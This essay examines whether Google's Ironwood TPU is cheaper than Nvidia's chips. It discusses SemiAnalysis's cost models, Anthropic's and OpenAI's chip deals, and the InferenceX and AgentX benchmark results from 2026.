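In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That is up to $10 billion per gigawatt, or about 30% of the systems' cost if they cost about $33 billion per gigawatt.

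An investment like this resembles a rebate, because OpenAI gets the money only as it installs the chips. It also fits how Nvidia's other investments seem to work. Patel and colleagues say cloud companies with Nvidia as a shareholder, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, have a clear incentive to keep TPUs and AMD's chips out of their data centres.

But OpenAI gives Nvidia shares in return for the investment. If Nvidia pays what any other investor would pay, OpenAI has sold $10 billion of stock for $10 billion and still bought its chips at full price. It gets a discount only if Nvidia overpays for the shares, or if OpenAI couldn't have raised the money as cheaply elsewhere. The companies had only signed a letter of intent, so it was too early to say that OpenAI had "already saved" anything. It is also unclear whether TPUs were the reason Nvidia offered to invest. Nvidia could have wanted to keep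 a customer with huge costs buying chips, or to compete with AMD and with the chip OpenAI was designing with Broadcom.

The claim also fits poorly with the rest of the article. A 30% discount would cut the GB200's hourly cost from $2.29 to $1.60, the same rate SemiAnalysis estimates Anthropic pays for Ironwood. If OpenAI's discount is real, a lab in its position would save nothing per hour by using TPUs. At equal MFU, the GB200 would be about 8% cheaper per useful FLOP because it is slightly faster.

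If Nvidia's equity investment counts as a discount, then Google's large investment in Anthropic and Broadcom's acceptance of notes for rent should count as discounts on TPUs. The analyst Jay Goldberg, whom KSL quotes, said that Nvidia was committing much of its financial strength to such deals and that Broadcom had to do the same. SemiAnalysis is at least consistent when it compares chip-hour costs, since it leaves out the support on both sides, but in its OpenAI claim it includes only Nvidia's.

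### A unique instance?

In his April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Jensen Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend". He argued that Anthropic had chosen TPUs because Google invested in it early, when Nvidia didn't.

SemiAnalysis's account partly supports him. Patel and colleagues write that Google invested aggressively in Anthropic to get TPUs used outside Google, and accepted a 15% cap on its stake and no voting rights. Amazon, which makes the competing Trainium chip, also invested early in Anthropic, and Sean reports that Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon. Anthropic also has former Google engineers, an advantage most customers lack.

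Google's early investment helps explain why Anthropic started using TPUs, but it is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic ordered so many more. Google has no voting rights in Anthropic, so it could not have used its shares to force the company to sign a $125 billion lease. In September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, Broadcom expected Anthropic to deploy about five gigawatts of the newer TPU8i in 2027, roughly five times its 2026 capacity. By then Anthropic knew from experience what the chips cost to run, so it is unlikely to have expanded this much if TPUs had been a bad deal.

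The deal can be good for Anthropic without TPUs being cheaper than Nvidia chips, though. Anthropic states in its S-1 that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" in which customers want more than it can supply. A company in that position buys any capacity it can profitably use. Anthropic uses Trainium, Nvidia and AMD chips as well as TPUs. It also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in the Colossus data centres, which run on Nvidia chips, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

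Anthropic could lease its racks partly because Broadcom backed most of the debt, and it may pay some of its later rent in notes instead of cash. A fast-growing lab might accept a higher hourly cost in exchange for these terms. It might also want a second supplier so that it can bargain with the first, an effect SemiAnalysis describes at OpenAI. Anthropic's orders are therefore strong evidence that TPUs can run a leading lab's models at scale, but much weaker evidence of a 30% or 52% saving.

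Huang's claim that the deal was "not a trend" has held up better than his explanation. Patel and colleagues expected further deals with Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a lab founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. In December 2025, Tan named SSI, Apple and Cohere as companies using TPUs through Google's cloud, but he didn't say how large their contracts were, and renting some capacity is a much smaller commitment than filling data centres with the chips.

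Meta would be a more important customer because it spends so much on AI hardware. It began renting TPUs for a few research teams in 2020 but cancelled the contracts in 2023. Patel and colleagues blame the TPU software, which worked poorly with PyTorch, the programming framework Meta's researchers use. Google has since begun building proper PyTorch support, mainly for Meta.

Broadcom's 2026 plans for Meta and OpenAI were for those companies' own chips. Broadcom agreed to supply several generations of Meta's MTIA chip, and OpenAI is contractually committed to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of its custom chips in 2027. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone aim to finance more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, but the OpenAI part isn't a TPU order. Tan had told investors in December 2025 that other large customers prefer to "control their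 own destiny" by designing their own chips. He contrasted this with moving from GPUs to TPUs, which he called "transactional", and a customer who can switch that easily can also switch back. Nvidia loses business in either case, but OpenAI's decision to build its own chip isn't evidence that Ironwood is cheap.

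## Benchmark tests of Ironwood against Nvidia systems

A public benchmark comparing the cost of TPUs and Nvidia chips came out in the same week as SemiAnalysis's article, and Google did badly in it. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, tested the TPUv6e (Trillium), the generation before Ironwood. Its load test sends a chip more and more simultaneous requests, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, until total output stops rising. The cost is the rental price divided by the output at 30 tokens per second per request. Aigazine reported that running Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cost $5.13 per million tokens on the TPU, almost five times the $1.06 on Nvidia's H100.

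Patel and colleagues had two objections to Artificial Analysis's test. It used vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, and vLLM's TPU version was only a couple of months old. Google and Anthropic use their own serving software, and SemiAnalysis believes TPUs running it deliver more performance per dollar than Nvidia's chips. The test also used Google's list price of $2.70 per chip-hour, which no large customer pays.

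The list price accounts for only part of the gap. At Google's three-year commitment price of $1.22 an hour, the TPU's cost would fall to about $2.32 per million tokens, still more than twice the H100's. To match the H100, the TPU would have to rent for about 56 cents an hour. Better software would have to close the remaining gap, and outsiders couldn't test Google's internal software. In Trelis' *TPU vs GPU*, a smaller comparison that also used vLLM, eight TPUv6e chips generated text only slightly faster than a single Nvidia H200, even though the model was Google's Gemma 27B.

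Neither result applies to Ironwood, which has about six times as much memory per chip and is the first TPU with native FP8. Nobody had published results for Ironwood by April 2026, when Jensen Huang used the lack of TPU results to defend Nvidia. He told Dwarkesh Patel that no platform in the world had a better ratio of performance to total cost than Nvidia's. He said anyone who wanted to prove otherwise could use SemiAnalysis's benchmark, but "TPU won't come, Trainium won't come." Neither had results in the benchmark at the time.

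### The September 2026 test

Five months later, on 7 September 2026, Ibarra and colleagues published the first third-party results for Google's Ironwood on InferenceX, the new name for SemiAnalysis's InferenceMAX benchmark. They compared Ironwood with the B200 and its Blackwell Ultra counterpart, the B300. All three chips ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them for each token, according to Google. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

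The test used FP8 throughout, so the model took up about 397 gigabytes. FP4 would halve that and reduce how much each chip reads from memory per token, but it would also make the model somewhat less accurate.

It also used aggregated serving, in which the same chips handle both stages of answering a request. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, which mostly takes memory bandwidth. With disaggregated serving, one group of chips handles prefill and passes its results to another group for decode, so an operator can tune and size each group separately.

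The cost per token depends heavily on how fast each user wants an answer. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia, Patel gave a hypothetical example of a chip that can serve 100 users at 10 tokens per second each, or one user at 250. The chip produces four times as many tokens per second when it serves 100 users, so each token costs a quarter as much. InferenceX therefore tests many settings and compares chips at the same speed per user.

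| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens/s per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens/s per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token at the highest-throughput setting | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |
| Hourly cost to the chip's owner (derived) | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| Tokens per second per chip at 100 tokens/s per user (derived) | 1,860 | 2,160 | 2,270 |

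The token counts include the prompt as well as the answer. At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood was 19% cheaper than the B200 and 34% cheaper than the B300. Its lead was largest at about 20 tokens per second per user, where it produced 50.4% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96.0% more than the B300. The "up to 50%" in the article's subtitle comes from this speed alone, at which users waited longest for Ironwood to start answering.

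Ironwood's lead was smaller when Ibarra and colleagues compared the chips by how long a complete answer took. Ironwood was about 8% cheaper than the B200 at a median of 20 seconds, but the B200 was cheaper at around 30 seconds.

### Measured speed and modelled cost

InferenceX measures how many tokens a chip produces, and SemiAnalysis converts them to dollars using its own TCO model. In the published figures, Ironwood produced only 5% more tokens per second than the B200 at the point where its lead was 50.4%. The rest of that lead, a factor of about 1.43 (1.504 ÷ 1.052), comes from SemiAnalysis's estimate of how much more a B200 costs per hour.

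Applying that factor to the purchaser's cost of $1.21 for Ironwood gives $1.73 for the B200, and the same calculation gives $2.26 for the B300. These results are close to the owners' costs of $1.84 for the GB200 and $2.36 for the GB300 in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). The comparison is a check on the derivation, but all of these numbers come from one cost model.

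At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood's tokens are cheaper than the B200's only because the chip costs less per hour to own. An Ironwood chip that costs $1.21 an hour and produces tokens at $0.181 per million must be producing about 1,860 tokens a second. The B200 must be producing about 2,160, which makes Ironwood about 14% slower per chip. Ibarra and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia's chips are faster across most of the curve.

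The benchmark is good evidence that Ironwood is about as fast as a B200 on this model, but it provides no evidence of what either chip costs. SemiAnalysis supplies both the speed measurements and the hourly costs, and an error in the hourly costs would cause a proportional error in the cost per token. For example, at 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood would lose its cost advantage over the B200 if it cost $1.48 an hour instead of $1.21. A customer renting Ironwood at $1.60, SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimate of Anthropic's price, would pay about 24 cents per million tokens, slightly more than someone who owns a B200. At the highest-throughput point, the renter would still get about 14% more tokens per dollar than the B200 owner.

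Nvidia prefers to compare systems by tokens per megawatt, which does not depend on the cost model, and considers this the most important measure for large AI data centres. The measure favours Nvidia, but it is also a reasonable choice for a company limited more by electricity than by money. If Ironwood and the B200 draw about the same power, Ironwood's 14% lower speed means it also produces 14% fewer tokens per megawatt.

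### The software behind the result

Customers couldn't yet download the software that produced the September results. It was a version of vLLM built on TorchTPU, which was in private beta, and Google planned to open-source it in mid-October. Until then, SemiAnalysis ran the TPU tests from its own copy of the benchmark's code instead of the public one.

TorchTPU is Google's response to the complaint that TPUs are hard to use from PyTorch. The previous version of vLLM for TPUs often relied on TorchAX, which translated each PyTorch operation into JAX, Google's framework. The layers of translation caused many problems. With TorchTPU, PyTorch treats the TPU as an ordinary device, much as it treats a GPU, so vLLM's developers can reuse most of their existing code. Google's compiler still turns the program into instructions for the chip, and engineers still have to write kernels by hand for the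 most important operations.

That handwork took hundreds of engineering hours for Qwen3.5 and other early models. Some of Qwen3.5's layers keep a running summary of the conversation for each request, and the software had been reserving far more memory for these summaries than the active requests needed. Engineers changed it to reserve one slot per request, which freed about 76 gigabytes and raised output by 18% in a test with short prompts and long answers. They also moved the sorting of tokens by expert to SparseCores, small processors on the TPU that are good at moving irregular data, and later rewrote that code for a further 12% gain.

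Some of the software improvements help any mixture-of-experts model, but others are specific to Qwen3.5, so a customer with a different model shouldn't expect the same result on the first day. This tuning doesn't make the comparison unfair, because Nvidia also tunes its software for benchmarks.

### Where Nvidia was ahead

Ibarra and colleagues restricted the test to FP8, which they consider the fair comparison, although Nvidia leads when its chips use FP4. But SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*, which compares an Nvidia B300 using FP4 with an older H100 using FP8, calls mixing formats "the honest way to compare what an operator can actually deploy today". By that standard, the September test should have allowed FP4 on Nvidia's chips. Which comparison is more useful to a buyer depends on whether their users would notice the loss of quality from FP4.

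The test also left out disaggregated serving, which Google had used internally for years but had only recently begun to prepare for customers. Ibarra and colleagues compared a GB300 rack using disaggregated serving with Ironwood using aggregated serving. The two were competitive for short and long response times, but the GB300 produced about 30% more per dollar in the middle range.

That gap is larger for customers. SemiAnalysis used Google's internal cost of $1.03 for this comparison, although it used the customer's cost for its headline results. A customer pays about 17% more per hour, which would increase the GB300's lead to about 50%.

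All of the September tests against the B200 and B300 also ran without speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. This lets the chip read the large model's weights less often without changing the answers. Ibarra and colleagues expected Ironwood to keep its cost advantage once both sides used speculative decoding and disaggregated serving, and they could test part of that prediction within two months.

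### AgentX, November 2026

AgentX is a harder and more realistic test. It replays recorded coding sessions in which an AI agent works through many steps, calls tools and starts sub-agents while its context grows. Most of the input at each step is text the model has already processed, so the result depends heavily on how well the system stores and reuses earlier computation. Nvidia can't easily dismiss the test, because SemiAnalysis credits several Nvidia engineers with helping to build it.

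On 5 November, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, published Ironwood's results on four open-weight models.

| Model | Format on Ironwood | Ironwood's performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | FP4 weights | Competitive with Nvidia |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | FP8 | 1.2 to 2.7 times that of the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X; behind Nvidia chips using FP4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B (Alibaba) | FP8 | Ahead of the GB300 using FP8 at every speed; level with the GB300 using FP4 |
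| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | FP4 weights | Competitive with the GB300; 1.15 to 2.5 times that of the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |

Ironwood can store weights in FP4 to save memory, but it has to convert them to a wider format for arithmetic. The GLM-5.2 comparison covers speeds from 60 to 300 tokens per second per user. Shan and colleagues use the word "competitive", which is consistent with a small Nvidia lead.

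The Qwen3.5 result matters most for the argument with Nvidia. In September the GB300 led with disaggregated serving. In November Ironwood used it too, through the open-source program llm-d, and beat the GB300 at the same precision. For this model, Google closed the gap within a few months, as SemiAnalysis had predicted. Nvidia is still the better choice for customers willing to run GLM-5.2 in FP4.

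Shan and colleagues write that Nvidia responded to the first Qwen3.5 result by having engineers and AI agents work through nights and weekends. At the prices outside customers pay, Nvidia's first counter-submission, a GB300 using FP4, was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Ironwood using FP8 across most of the curve. The same article describes Ironwood as only level with the GB300 in FP4, perhaps because Nvidia's results improved between the two comparisons. InferenceX updates its results continually, so a lead can be short-lived.

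The 1.64 ratio again depends partly on estimated costs. If SemiAnalysis still put the GB300 at about $2.36 an hour and Ironwood at $1.21, the GB300 cost 1.95 times as much. For Ironwood to produce 1.64 times as many tokens per dollar, the GB300 would have had to produce about 19% more tokens per chip, so its disadvantage would come entirely from its higher cost.

Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a further reply. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia could regain a slight lead by using FP4 against Ironwood's FP8, but believe it can't catch up on some models when both chips use FP8.

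### Models shaped for GPUs

The sizes of an open model's layers can also make it run better on one chip than another. In the Sequoia interview, Dylan Patel said that DeepSeek had shaped the experts in its V3 model for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and those in V4 for Blackwell and Huawei's chips. He called TPUs "objectively an amazing chip" but said they "suck at running DeepSeek". Other models run very well on TPUs and poorly on Nvidia's chips.

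The main reason is Ironwood's 256-wide matrix unit. In DeepSeek's attention layers, the vectors that the model compares are 192 numbers long, split into parts of 128 and 64. Even if engineers pack them together, both parts fill only three-quarters of the unit's width.

Patel argues that this is what people really mean by Nvidia's "CUDA moat", the advantage Nvidia supposedly gets from its programming platform, CUDA. AI models can now write much of the low-level code for a new chip. But a company that wants to serve or customise an open model has to accept the shapes the model's developers chose, and most developers chose shapes that suit GPUs. Google could gain a similar advantage by releasing strong open models with shapes that suit TPUs.

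The November results weaken this argument somewhat. Patel named Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba among the developers that design their models for GPUs, and Shan and colleagues say that Meta's Muse Spark Open was designed for GPUs too. Ironwood was at least competitive on the models from all four developers. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Ironwood's lower hourly cost means it can be 30% slower than a B200, or 46% slower than a B300, and still match its performance per dollar.

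DeepSeek, Patel's example of a bad fit, was not among the four models. Ibarra and colleagues explain that a model with suitable shapes takes weeks to get running well, while an unsuitable one needs new kernels before it reaches parity. They think Google is sensible to start with the easier models. I agree, but the published results probably make Ironwood look better than it would on an average open model.

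### Training

InferenceX and AgentX only test inference, which means running a finished model. SemiAnalysis's largest claimed savings are for training, where it assumes that Google and Anthropic reach 40% MFU on Ironwood. A high token rate in serving doesn't confirm that number, because decoding speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, while training speed depends mostly on arithmetic and the network between chips. Patel also told Sequoia that Anthropic mainly trains on TPUs and serves its models more on Trainium and GPUs, so the benchmarks cover the work for which Anthropic had used TPUs least.

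The little public evidence on training favours Nvidia. Aigazine reported figures from LinkedIn in which the GB300 trained Qwen3-235B at 6,131 tokens per second per chip, compared with 4,151 for Ironwood. On other models, the GB300 was up to 1.9 times as fast. Both chips used BF16, a 16-bit format in which each runs at half its FP8 speed.

Ironwood was 32% slower than the GB300 here, whereas SemiAnalysis's MFU assumptions imply that it would be about 23% faster. If the GB300 reached 30% MFU, Ironwood reached only about 22%. Anthropic would break even at 19% on SemiAnalysis's 2025 prices, so it would still save about 13%, instead of 52%. At the 1.9-fold gap, Ironwood's MFU would be about 17%, and Anthropic would lose money compared with owning a GB300.

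These figures deserve little weight because they come from a social media post and cover open models that may suit GPUs better. They also don't measure what Anthropic's engineers achieve with their own models and software. But they are a reason not to apply the 40% figure to an ordinary customer, and nobody has published a measurement that supports it for Anthropic either.

### Vera Rubin

Nvidia's newest system is Vera Rubin, the successor to the GB300. SemiAnalysis estimates that it costs its owner about $3.57 per GPU-hour, almost three times Ironwood's $1.21, so it has to be much faster than Ironwood to compete on price.

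The cloud company CoreWeave tested a pre-production Rubin rack on DeepSeek R1 in July 2026. From these early results, which SemiAnalysis had not verified, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball calculated that Rubin was about 1.5 times cheaper per token than a GB200 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about three times cheaper at 200. CoreWeave's headline claim of a tenfold gain per megawatt used GB200 results from 2025, and Nvidia's software had improved a lot since then.

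In August, Nvidia made much larger claims. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reported up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on the AgentX workload, and IT Brief New Zealand also reported a claim of up to 35 times lower cost per token. Nvidia made these measurements itself, and SemiAnalysis had yet to review them. Both figures are maximums, and Rubin's lead varies with speed. In CoreWeave's test, its lead over the GB300 per megawatt was about twofold at ordinary speeds and reached 5.4-fold only at 300 tokens per second per user, where the GB300 could barely run the model.

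Rubin's 1.5-fold advantage over the GB200 is about as large as Ironwood's best lead over the B200 in September. The tests used different models and number formats, so we can't tell from them whether Ironwood or Rubin is cheaper, but a buyer choosing between the two shouldn't count on the savings Ironwood had over Blackwell. Google's next inference chip, the TPU 8i, has native FP4, and Ibarra and colleagues expect it to be competitive with Rubin. They plan to test it on InferenceX with both sides using FP4.
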